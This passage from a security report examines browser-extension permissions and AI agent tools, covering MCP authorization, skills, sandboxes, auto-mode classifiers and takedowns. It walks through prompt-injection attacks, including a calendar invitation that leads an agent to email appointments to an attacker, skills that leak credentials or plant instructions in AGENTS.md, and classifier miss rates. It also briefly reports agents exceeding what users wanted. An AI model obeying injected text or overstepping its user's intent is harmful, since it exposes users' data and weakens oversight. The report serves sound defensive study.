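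### How the defences performed in 2012

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reviewed Chrome's 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones. They used each extension, inserted malicious data into its network traffic, read its source code and built working attacks to confirm the flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions.

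| Defence | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | All 100 extensions | Only 3 had vulnerable content scripts |
| Privilege separation | 61 extensions, assuming an attacker controlled the content script | 38 gave the attacker none of the core's privileges, 19 gave some and 4 gave all |
| Permissions | 27 extensions with a vulnerable core | 12 exposed every website, 8 exposed sensitive data or sites, 3 exposed little and 4 exposed nothing |

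Without permissions, all 27 extensions with a vulnerable core would have given an attacker every privilege the browser had. Permissions reduced the damage in more than half of these cases. Carlini and colleagues recommended them as a second line of defence.

In 44 of the 50 flaws in the core, the extension loaded scripts or data over an unencrypted connection, which someone on the same Wi-Fi network could alter. The researchers calculated that two bans on unsafe coding practices would prevent 47 of the 50, and their work contributed to Google's decision to make stricter rules mandatory. Extensions still have exploitable bugs. *Extending a Hand to Attackers* reports 59 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, many of them with more than 10 million users.

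Carlini and colleagues left malicious extensions out of their study, and the defences do much less against them. Isolation mainly protects the extension from the page. The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says that isolation is not meant to protect the page from the extension. Privilege separation does not constrain a malicious author, because the same person writes the content script, the core and the messages between them. Permissions constrain the author, but the author chooses which ones to request.

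Permissions are more useful against someone who takes over an existing extension. An attacker who can publish an update can include a new manifest (*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) incorrectly states that the attacker can't change it). But requesting more access may alert users, so the attacker has a good reason to stay within the permissions users have already granted.

### The kinds of access a user can grant

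Under Chrome's original plan, a user had to accept all of an extension's permissions or not install it. Chrome now offers narrower choices. The warnings below come from Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, which describes the older Manifest V2 format.

| Kind of access | When the user grants it | Warning | What a malicious extension could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named sites | At installation | "Read and change your data on" the named site | Those sites, whenever the user visits them |
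| All sites | At installation | "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" | Almost every page the user opens |
| Current tab (`activeTab`) | By clicking the extension | None | That page, until the user leaves it or closes the tab |
| Optional permission | When the extension asks for it during use | A dialog, for permissions that have a warning | Whatever the user accepted |

Page Notes could use `activeTab` to let people add a note to the current page, but when they returned, it could not show the note until they clicked the extension again. Many publishers will prefer to request access to all sites because that makes the extension more convenient.

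Users can also restrict an extension after installing it. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* describes controls that let users withhold access to sites the extension requested, and the browser then blocks the extension on those sites. Firefox treats site access as optional for Manifest V3 extensions, so these extensions have to request it after installation.

When an update adds permissions that carry new warnings, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees to them. Chrome compares the warnings attached to permissions, not the permissions themselves, so an update can add a permission without interrupting the user if the new one has no warning or if a broader permission already covers it.

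Suppose somebody buys Page Notes, which already has access to all sites. The buyer's first update adds the `cookies` permission so the extension can copy session cookies. Google's list of permissions with warnings doesn't include `cookies`, so under this rule Chrome would install the update without prompting the user.

A buyer may also be able to restore permissions the extension no longer uses. Chrome keeps a record of every permission a user has granted to an extension and not revoked. If version 1 had access to browsing history, version 2 removed it and version 3 restores it, people who installed version 1 see no new permission request.

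Honest developers need to know when an update will interrupt their users with a permission request. Oliver Dunk, replying to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, recommended a tool that shows developers what users will see. An attacker could use the same tool to make sure an update triggers no request.

### Why a translator needs the access a thief wants

Consider an imaginary extension that translates every foreign-language page its user opens. It can't wait for a click or work from a fixed list of sites, so it needs access to all of them. Reduced to its essentials, the code that sends text for translation might look like this:

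```js
// Content script: read the page
chrome.runtime.sendMessage({ text: document.body.innerText });

// Extension core: send the text for translation
chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener(({ text }) => {
  fetch("https://translate.example/api", {
    method: "POST",
    body: text
  });
});
```

When a translation extension sends page text to its publisher's server, the server can delete the text after translating it or secretly keep a copy, which might include a private email or a bank statement. The permissions, the warning and the code in the browser are identical in both cases, so neither the user nor a reviewer who reads the package can tell an honest publisher from a thief.

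Someone who only occasionally needs a translation could use an extension with `activeTab`, so a thief would get only the pages that person chose to translate. But the extension could still access everything on those pages, because Chrome has no permission that lets it read an article but not a password typed beside it. Nayak, Khandelwal and Fawaz, in *Exposing and Addressing Security Vulnerabilities in Browser Text Input Fields*, criticise browser permissions as too coarse for this reason, and found plain-text passwords in the source code of some web pages.

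A browser can't put all passwords off limits to extensions, because password managers need to read and fill them in. Ad blockers have an equally good reason for broad access, because they have to act while each page loads, before the user could click anything. Under Chrome's older rules, they did this by inspecting the browser's requests to websites, which can include session cookies.

### What users understand and notice

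Users must decide whether to trust an extension largely from a short warning. In *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) surveyed 353 people online about their knowledge of permission requests, attitudes to them and preferences. The researchers criticise the requests for giving very little information about an extension's access to personal data and browsing behaviour. For example, "Read and change all your data" is accurate but doesn't mention passwords or bank balances.

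Some warnings can also make a harmless feature sound alarming. An extension may request the `tabs` permission only to open new tabs, but the user sees a warning that it can read their browsing history. Google acknowledges that this warning can seem unrelated to what the extension does.

The broadest warning, for access to all sites, is also very common. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) found that 40,363 of 119,152 Chrome extensions (34%) requested this access. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports that a typical user has 8 to 12 extensions. If someone chose ten at random from the store, about three would show this warning. A user who had accepted it three times without visible harm would have little reason to refuse it the fourth time.

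Refusing every such extension would not be a reliable defence either, because malware often lists individual sites instead, as Hsu and colleagues found.

Users may not notice even visible problems after they install an extension. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Content Inclusion in Web Browsers* (2020) describes a study in which 80 students visited Amazon, Walmart and Alibaba in browsers with extensions that inserted advertisements. Roughly half would have clicked on advertisements that might have come from an extension rather than the site. The study tested whether people recognised altered pages, not whether they understood permission warnings. An extension that copies an email may be harder to notice than one that inserts advertisements, because it need not change the page.

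### Extensions that ask for more than they use

Some extensions request access that none of their features need, which gives anyone who later steals or buys the extension more to exploit. *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions* (Rana and Nagda, 2014) compared the permissions that 9,558 popular Chrome extensions requested with those their code used. Almost half had at least one unused permission. Most of these had only one, but 192 extensions had four or more.

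The true share may have been lower, because Rana and Nagda looked for uses of each permission only in background scripts. An extension's pop-up window can use permissions too, so their method would have counted as unused any permission that only the pop-up needed.

Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, reported by Dark Reading, in which 51% requested overly permissive access. This figure is similar to the earlier one, but it measures how broad the access is, not whether the extension uses it. An extension can use all of its dangerously broad access, as the translator does, so the two figures don't show that over-asking stayed constant for a decade.

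Unused permissions are often a sign of carelessness. Interviews with 21 extension developers for *I have no idea how to make it safer* suggest that many recognise the risks but lack the knowledge or resources to deal with them. Stores could automatically flag unused permissions before publication. This would catch an old permission that the developer of Page Notes forgot to remove, but not a malicious translation extension, which uses every permission it requests.

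### What Manifest V3 narrowed

Besides banning remote code, Manifest V3 changed how extensions can handle network requests. Previously, an extension could inspect each request and decide whether to block or alter it. Chrome now generally requires the extension to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. An ad blocker can therefore block advertisements without seeing the contents of the user's requests.

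Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes built test extensions for Chrome and found that, under Manifest V3, an extension could no longer alter requests while inspecting them but could still watch them and steal cookies. One of the extensions used the `cookies` permission to copy cookies, which the researchers then used to open their test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook in a different browser without entering a password.

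Researchers have proposed letting websites mark cookies that no extension may read, and have built a version of Chromium that enforces this. A malicious translation extension could still read a bank statement on the screen, but it couldn't copy a protected login cookie and give a thief continuing access to the account. Some extensions need to read cookies, so websites would have to choose which cookies to protect.

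#### The ad-blocker dispute

Makers of ad blockers complained that fixed rules would make it harder to respond to new kinds of ads and trackers. They also objected to limits on the number of rules, and worried that ads would briefly appear when Chrome put an extension's background script to sleep. Critics suspected a commercial motive, since Google makes money from advertising. Google raised the rule limits and changed how long background scripts could run, but some developers still expected their products to get worse.

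*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, whose V3 version is called uBlock Origin Lite. The researchers ran each version on 114 websites ten times and compared the results with those from a browser that had no ad blocker. On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer advertisements and 1.62 more trackers per site than the V2 versions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

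These results are good evidence against a large loss, but they don't rule out a smaller one. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests the V3 versions could still block about 0.8 fewer advertisements per site, when the blockers typically stopped two or three. The main test covered only home pages of popular sites, with default settings and a European internet address. It did not test how quickly each blocker could respond to a new kind of advertisement, which was one of the developers' main concerns.

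The researchers found little flickering, but the V3 versions more often left empty boxes where advertisements had been. Of 100 side-by-side comparisons, 14 showed empty boxes only under V3 and 2 only under V2.

For ordinary browsing, then, ad blockers could give up a powerful form of access with little measured downside. This improves security for people whose ad blocker relies on the new rules, but it doesn't protect them from other extensions, which can still request access to all sites and watch network traffic for some other stated purpose.

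### Malicious AI-themed extensions under the new rules

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 Chrome extensions that mentioned AI and appeared between January and mid-September 2025. They identified 154 previously unreported malicious extensions and added 187 from public reports, for a total of 341. They studied 29 of these with generative AI themes in detail. Their case studies show that an extension can still do a lot under Manifest V3.

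One of them, Supersonic AI, offered to summarise emails and write replies in Gmail and Outlook. When the user asked for a reply, the extension sent the whole email thread to its publisher's server. It also sent emails there to be summarised as soon as the user opened them, and in one test this included a LinkedIn verification code. The researchers describe this as theft, but an honest email assistant that relied on a remote model might send the same data. The network traffic proves that the publisher received the emails, but not that it misused them. The extension had only 26 installs, so it is more useful as an example of the translator problem than as evidence of widespread harm.

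The evidence against DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant is stronger. It imitated the real DeepSeek service and passed users' questions to it, so the answers looked right. It also contacted a server that several security companies had flagged as malicious. The extension's first two versions were clean. A later update added the server's address and rewrote an already obscured 8,000-line script, so comparing the code before and after the update showed many changes unrelated to the address.

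Like the 319 search hijackers, Perplexity Search changed the browser's search setting so that questions typed into the address bar passed through the publisher's server before reaching the real Perplexity. It did not need to read web pages to do this. Perplexity's official extension uses the same setting but sends questions directly to Perplexity.

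## Permissions for agent tools

Chrome stops an extension from using any permission not listed in its manifest, but agent tools have no manifest that every agent enforces. What a tool can do depends on the computer account the agent runs under, the access tokens the tool can reach, and how readily the model acts on the tool's text.

### Access that a tool inherits

The PDF skill shown earlier declares only a name and a description. If the agent runs its `extract.py` script outside a sandbox, the operating system treats it as a program the user started. The script can then read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables (settings that often hold programs' keys), and send them anywhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, call this "ambient authority", meaning that the skill gets the agent's access without anyone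 granting it each credential.

A skill that declares no permissions still has all of this access, because the operating system never reads the skill's header. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran live ransomware after a single approval. A skill can also write instructions into files that agents load at startup, such as `AGENTS.md`, and so affect sessions in which nobody uses the skill.

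Access tokens let a tool reach systems beyond the user's machine. If the agent is logged in to a company's customer database, a skill can instruct the agent to query the database even if the skill has no access to the token.

Some attacks only require the model to follow a tool's instructions. Unit 42 found a skill for comparing financial products with instructions to always use the publisher's referral links. The agent only had to fetch a product list from the web and present it as advice, so restricting its access to files and accounts would have made little difference.

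### Credentials leaked by skills

The access a skill inherits can do harm even when the skill's author is honest. Chen and colleagues sampled a random tenth of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP by February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling and ran the candidates in a sandbox with fake keys. Three reviewers then confirmed problems in 520 of the 17,022 sampled skills (3.1%). Of those 520, 437 had problems caused by carelessness and 83 were malicious. The same rate across the marketplace would mean about 5,200 affected skills.

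Debugging messages caused 73.5% of the flaws in the careless skills. An invented example shows how:

```python
token = os.environ["CRM_TOKEN"]
print("Connecting with", token)  # left over from testing
```

This script shows the key on the developer's own screen when a developer runs it, but puts it into the model's context when an agent runs it. A hostile web page that the model reads later in the session could contain instructions to reveal the key.

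The researchers found about three quarters of the cases only by considering a skill's description and code together. A scanner that looks for passwords in code would miss many of them, because the line that does the printing contains no password.

Chen and colleagues rated 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable, almost all of them during routine use. For a key in a debugging message, "exploitable" is better read as exposed than as stolen, since an attacker still needs a way to get the key out of the conversation. The count may also be too low, because the first keyword search excluded 8,343 skills from further testing.

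### Who enforces each limit

Users and companies can restrict agent tools in several ways, but some of these restrictions depend on the tool's honesty.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Can a dishonest tool ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | The service that holds the user's data | No, but it can misuse anything the scopes allow |
| Read-only and destructive labels | The agent's software, if it uses them | Yes; the publisher writes the labels |
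| Approval prompts | The agent's software | Not for calls the agent makes, but a program that is already running can act without one |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | No, if the tool runs inside it |
| Separate credentials | The service that receives each token | No, unless it can read the other tools' tokens |

### Token scopes and separate credentials

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a remote tool server can start with narrow access and request more later. When the agent first calls the server without a token, the server responds that a scope such as `files:read` is required. The client sends the user to an authorization server, which asks for consent and issues a token with that scope. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server rejects the request and responds that `files:write` is required. The client can then ask the user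 to approve a broader token.

A connector often involves two tokens. The agent uses the first to call the tool server, and the tool server uses the second to reach the user's account on another service, such as a calendar. Only the second token's scopes protect against a dishonest publisher, because the publisher's own server checks the first token's scopes. The calendar service checks the second token's scopes, so a tool server with a read-only token can't delete events.

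A dishonest publisher can still request too much at the start. Under MCP, clients should request every scope the server lists if the server doesn't specify which ones a call needs. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the publisher writes it, and the user's last chance to object is the consent screen.

MCP also requires a separate token for each protected remote server. The client must state which server a token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. A malicious weather server therefore can't use the token it receives to open the user's files on another server, as long as that other server checks what the token was issued for.

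These rules leave gaps because authorization is optional in MCP and local servers take their credentials from the environment. If a developer keeps the keys for email, cloud storage and a database in one set of environment variables and starts three local servers from it, each server can read all three keys. Starting each server with only its own key helps, but a server running under the same user account may still find the other keys in files on disk.

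#### What the July 2026 revision changed

The security changes in the July 28 revision of MCP mainly protect the sign-in process. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check the authorization server's identity when a sign-in reply includes it. This prevents an attack in which someone who runs one authorization server tricks a client into handing over a sign-in code from another. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their identity, so the check can't protect users of servers that leave it out.

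Clients must also keep separate registration credentials for each authorization server. The revision discourages the old method of registering clients automatically and prefers one in which a client supplies the web address of its own description. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that this proves control of the address but not which program on the user's computer will receive the sign-in code, so a malicious local program could pose as a well-known client.

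The revision also removed protocol-level sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who uses prompt injection to read a handle has a valid credential.

Kale's warning applies only to servers without authorization and to those that skip a check required by the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP forbids servers with authorization to treat a handle as proof of identity, and advises them to tie each handle to the signed-in user, which would make a stolen handle useless to someone with a different account. On servers without authorization, the handle is the only proof a caller can offer, and MCP recommends making it hard to guess and letting it expire.

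None of these changes limits what a tool does with access the user has properly granted.

### Labels that publishers write

An MCP server can attach labels to its tools that describe their effects. A calendar tool might have these:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

Labels can mark a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, or as not dealing with outside parties. They can also mark it as destructive or as safe to call twice. A client might use them to skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one.

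The publisher of a tool that deletes files can label it read-only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore requires clients to distrust labels unless they trust the server. According to the MCP project, most clients in March 2026 treated installation as a sign of trust. MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers had asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust.

One option is for clients to believe only the labels that make a tool look more dangerous, since publishers have little reason to lie in that direction. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does something close to this. It always asks for approval when a tool is labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. Under MCP, clients should assume the worst when a label is missing, but they vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

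A tool with an accurate read-only label can still leak data. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, but the agent could put a password in the URL it requests, and the website's owner would receive it.

### How often people approve without reading

An approval prompt should let the user catch such a request, because MCP advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before sending them. This protection depends on the user reading and understanding the prompt. A prompt to run `extract.py` shows the script's name but not what it will do. A local server that is already running can also copy files without the agent calling it, so no prompt appears.

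Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they gave larger decisions more thought.

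In an Anthropic test, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles the warning fatigue of extension users.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm, so they may have been less careful than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces prompts. Still, the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, because early and late prompts appeared in the same environment.

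Many users have already removed permission prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

#### Replacing the user with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode, the default for most individual and team plans since August 2026, has a second model review risky actions instead of asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text that tools return, so a malicious tool can mislead the agent but can't send text directly to the second model.

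Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. It did less well on 52 real cases, collected earlier in the year, in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, usually because it wrongly treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that a person review major changes to live systems.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the effect of automated checks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

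### Sandboxes for files and network

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any action outside a set boundary, even if the user approved it or the model classified it as safe. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An attacker can make an agent with unrestricted network access send out the SSH keys it reads, and an agent that can write to any file may be able to change the settings that confine it.

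In the Codex desktop app, command-line tool and editor extension, the default sandbox turns off network access, and the agent must ask before editing files outside the project. For its own staff, OpenAI lists the destinations Codex may contact, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandbox protects the user only from the programs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, including scripts that a skill runs through the shell. Anthropic states in its documentation that local tool servers and hooks still run with the user's full access, so the sandbox does not protect a user who installs a malicious tool server from npm. To confine the server as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

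The file tools built into Claude Code also work outside that sandbox. According to the University of Vermont's guide, they follow permission rules that Claude Code checks before a tool runs. A sandbox rule that blocks a folder therefore doesn't stop the agent from reading that folder with a built-in file tool, unless a permission rule also blocks it.

MCP recommends sandboxes for local servers but doesn't require them, and a sandbox on the user's machine can't confine a remote server. MCP does require clients that offer one-click installation to show the complete startup command and get the user's approval. A user can spot an attack written into that command but not one inside the package it starts.

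### A calendar reader and an email sender

All of these limits can work as designed and still let data out. Suppose Ana connects two legitimate tools to her agent, one with read-only access to her calendar and one that can send email but not read her inbox.

An attacker sends Ana a meeting invitation, and the event's description contains a request to email the next month of appointments to an outside address. The attack then takes four steps:

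1. Ana asks what she has on tomorrow.
2. The agent calls the calendar tool, which returns her events, including the attacker's text.
3. The model follows the text as an instruction and collects the month's appointments.
4. The agent calls the email tool, which sends them to the attacker.

The calendar token allows reading and the email token allows sending, so both services accept the calls. Each tool is labeled accurately and uses only its own credential. If both tools are remote, a sandbox on Ana's computer has nothing to block. An approval prompt before the email is sent could protect her if she reads it.

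Model Context Protocol uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. A calendar tool supplies the first two, and an email tool supplies the third. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

Reviewing tools one at a time can't catch a risk that arises only when a user installs two of them together. With just twenty tools, a directory would have 190 possible pairs to review. Banning risky pairs wouldn't work either, since many people want an agent that can use both their calendar and their email.

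### Rules on where data may go

A data-flow rule looks at what has already happened in the session. For Ana's tools it might be:

```text
after the calendar tool returns:
    mark the session "private data" and "outside text"
before the email tool sends:
    if the session has both marks
    and Ana did not name the recipient:
        ask Ana, or refuse
```

The agent's software applies the rule, so the model can't bypass it. The rule stops the attack but still lets Ana ask the agent to send her agenda to a colleague she names. It would also interrupt some legitimate requests, such as "send the notes to everyone at the meeting", because the recipients' addresses come from the calendar.

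*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more precise method, called CaMeL, that tracks each piece of data separately. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside text. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as names and dates. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. The program for Ana's question about tomorrow would have no email step, and the invitation couldn't add one.

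On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop is largest on tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as "do what my manager's email asks". Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, and it can't stop an invitation from putting false information into a summary.

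Auto mode now includes looser rules of the same kind. Before Claude Code sends code to a repository, the checking model receives information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the checking model with synthetic attacks, including attempts to send data out. The model missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic gave it these rules and more information about its surroundings, and 7% afterwards. Because a model still makes the judgment, the rules don't provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

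Classifiers also disrupt work less. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Claude usually finds another way to finish, so most wrong blocks lead only to a retry. These figures measure interruptions, so they can't be compared directly with the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL.

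Data-flow rules depend on identifying which tools read private data, return outside text or send data out. GitHub and OpenAI employees have proposed standard MCP labels for trust and sensitivity, but these were still drafts in March 2026, and the July revision's list of changes doesn't include them. If publishers label their own tools, a dishonest publisher could mark a stranger's text as trustworthy. A directory could instead assign the labels during its review, which would let the agent's software detect risky combinations of tools that the reviewers never tested.

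### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

The evidence favours using permission prompts rarely. A user is more likely to read three requests a day, each about sending data to a new recipient or deleting something permanently, than a hundred. Scopes, sandboxes and data-flow rules would handle other actions without asking the user. Auto mode already refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To proceed, the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

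The objection to limiting permissions is that a general-purpose agent is useful because it can do things nobody planned for. A coding agent may need a new package, an unfamiliar website and a company database within the same hour. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. People turn limits off if they interrupt too much work, as the sessions without permission checks show. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because busier developers are more likely to choose it.

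The objection is strongest against fixed limits that apply to every task. An agent can have broad access over a week without having it all at once. It could read strangers' web pages in one session that has no access to private files, and open the company database in another that can't contact new addresses. Scopes that widen on request work similarly, though MCP clients normally keep the earlier scopes when they add new ones, so a token's permissions tend to grow.

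Some jobs can't be divided like this. An assistant that answers a person's email has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies. Its user can limit it to writing drafts. The user can also let it reply only to the original sender, but that sender may be the attacker.

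## Removing malicious tools from stores, copies and machines

Permissions limit the harm a malicious tool can do before anyone discovers it. After discovery, somebody has to do three separate jobs: take down the listing so nobody new installs the tool, disable the copies people already have, and revoke any credentials the tool stole.

Suppose Google takes down the Page Notes extension for copying session cookies. It keeps running for people who already installed it until Chrome disables it. Even then, the thief can keep using the copied cookies until the websites end those sessions.

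### How Chrome and Firefox disable installed copies

Chrome's response depends on why an extension left the store. According to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*, Chrome has warned users since version 117 when a developer withdraws an extension they have installed, or when Google takes it down for a policy violation or marks it as malware. Users can remove the extension, or hide the warning and keep it. As described earlier, users can re-enable an extension that Chrome disables over an unresolved violation, but not one it disables as malware.

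Chrome shows no warning while a developer still has time to fix a possible violation or appeal, so people may keep using an extension that Google already suspects.

Mozilla maintains a blocklist that Firefox downloads. Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist* describes packing the list into Bloom filters, a compact format for checking whether an item belongs to a large set. Hard and soft blocks both disable an extension, but users can turn it back on only if the block is soft. Mozilla designed soft blocks to prevent new installations of the affected version and let Firefox update it to an approved one.

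Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* reserves blocking for extensions that appear to break its policies intentionally, have critical security flaws, compromise privacy or seriously bypass users' consent. Mozilla can limit a block to particular versions, which suits an extension like Cyberhaven's, where one version was malicious and the next was clean.

### Extensions that outlasted their takedown

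GhostPoster was a group of 17 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Edge that hijacked affiliate links and added tracking code to pages. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* puts their downloads at more than 840,000. Mozilla and Microsoft took down the listings, but LayerX's *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* reports that installed copies stayed active unless users removed them. The number still running must have been lower than the download count. Mozilla could already disable the Firefox copies but, by LayerX's account, had not yet done so. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) gives a similar warning about existing copies of ModHeader.

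An extension that returns to the store can also reach its old users again. On January 14, 2026, Google removed AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI, which had more than 300,000 installs, after OX Security found that it copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026), the operator relisted it within two weeks and sent new versions to the copies still installed.

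On July 31 the operator added 21 lines of code that opened an affiliate link whenever the extension updated or a user uninstalled it. Netskope, which sells protection against such extensions, reported the extension to Google before publishing its findings on August 11. The extension was still in the store on August 25, with 200,000 users. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) reports that the extension's listing falsely named DeepSeek AI as the developer.

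Opening unwanted links is much less harmful than stealing conversations, but the operator could use the same updates to deliver something worse. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of the Urban VPN company's extensions also returned after removal, with clean versions from January. Google has good reason to let publishers correct mistakes, but when it has removed an extension for stealing data, Chrome could keep the old copies disabled until each user agrees to turn it back on.

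### Malware that Chrome removed and Edge kept

A takedown in one store does not trigger a takedown in another. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass started with 6,000 pairs of Chrome and Edge extensions that appeared to be the same product. They looked for Edge versions that closely resembled Chrome versions Google had removed as malware, then inspected the code and tried to trigger the malicious behaviour.

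Researchers confirmed 13 malicious Edge extensions. Eleven of these, with almost 134,000 users, were still available when the study period ended in March 2025. On average, those 11 stayed on Edge for 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions.

That average describes the extensions Microsoft missed, so it is not Microsoft's usual response time. Including the two that had already left the Edge store lowers it to 480 days. In 26 of the 63 pairs whose Chrome version had been removed as malware, the Edge version was gone too. However, the count of 13 is a minimum, because the researchers matched extensions by similar names and descriptions, and publishers of malware were more likely to use different developer names in the two stores.

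One of the 13 was a free screen recorder that copied users' Facebook cookies every two days. Google removed it on August 29, 2024. Its publisher updated the Edge version twice soon afterwards without removing the malicious code, and that version stayed listed for more than a year.

Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven extensions to Microsoft on December 16, 2025. By the next day, Microsoft had confirmed that five were malicious and removed them. Much of the delay in removing them therefore seems to have occurred because Microsoft didn't know which extensions to check.

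Google has also missed Microsoft's removals. Save image as Type, which converts pictures to other formats, stayed on Chrome for about a year after Microsoft reportedly removed it from Edge, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft banned this malicious extension*. 9to5Google reports that the extension gained at least a million users and remained on Chrome until March 2026. Google then disabled installed copies, and users saw a malware alert, according to Android Authority.

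### What a shared removal list would need

Stores could close much of this gap by telling each other what they remove and why, as Chaudhry and colleagues recommend. If Page Notes turned malicious, an entry might look like this invented one:

```json
{
  "name": "Page Notes",
  "ids": { "chrome": "chrome-id", "edge": "edge-id" },
  "versions": ["2.4", "2.5"],
  "code_fingerprint": "structure-7f31",
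  "servers": ["notes.example"],
  "reason": "malware: copies session cookies",
  "removed": "2026-08-03",
  "appeal": "pending"
}
```

IDs alone are not enough, because an extension has a different ID in each store and gets a new one if its publisher uploads it again. One of the AiFrame extensions came back under a new ID within two weeks.

Ordinary hashes also miss many copies because developers often compress their code separately for each store, which changes the names inside it. Chaudhry and colleagues tried a fuzzy hash, which tolerates small differences, but it found some similarity in only 196 of 586 pairs of versions. Adding methods that compare the structure of the code raised this to 397. The list would need fingerprints of that structure, along with the addresses of the servers that malicious versions contact.

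The stores would also have to record removal reasons more consistently. Edge and Firefox don't publish them, and 72% of removed Chrome extensions have no published reason, partly because the figure includes extensions that developers withdrew. Google removed one extension and changed its label to malware eight months later, in March 2025, although the code had not changed. Google also labeled the Chrome versions in seven other pairs as malware, but the researchers could not establish that they were malicious.

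A store should treat another store's entry on the shared list as a reason for an urgent review. If every store automatically removed listed extensions, one company's mistake would take a legitimate extension out of all of them.

### Copied skills and the Paperclip campaign

Skills are harder to remove because anyone can copy a skill's folder into another directory, repository or project. Attackers also republish them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared from the directory on February 3, 2026, while a variant called `clawdhub1` remained active with almost 100 installations.

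A larger campaign that summer imitated the AI tools Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker copied Paperclip's repository on July 2. Three days later, clean copies of its skills appeared on skills.sh, a directory run by Vercel. On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials.

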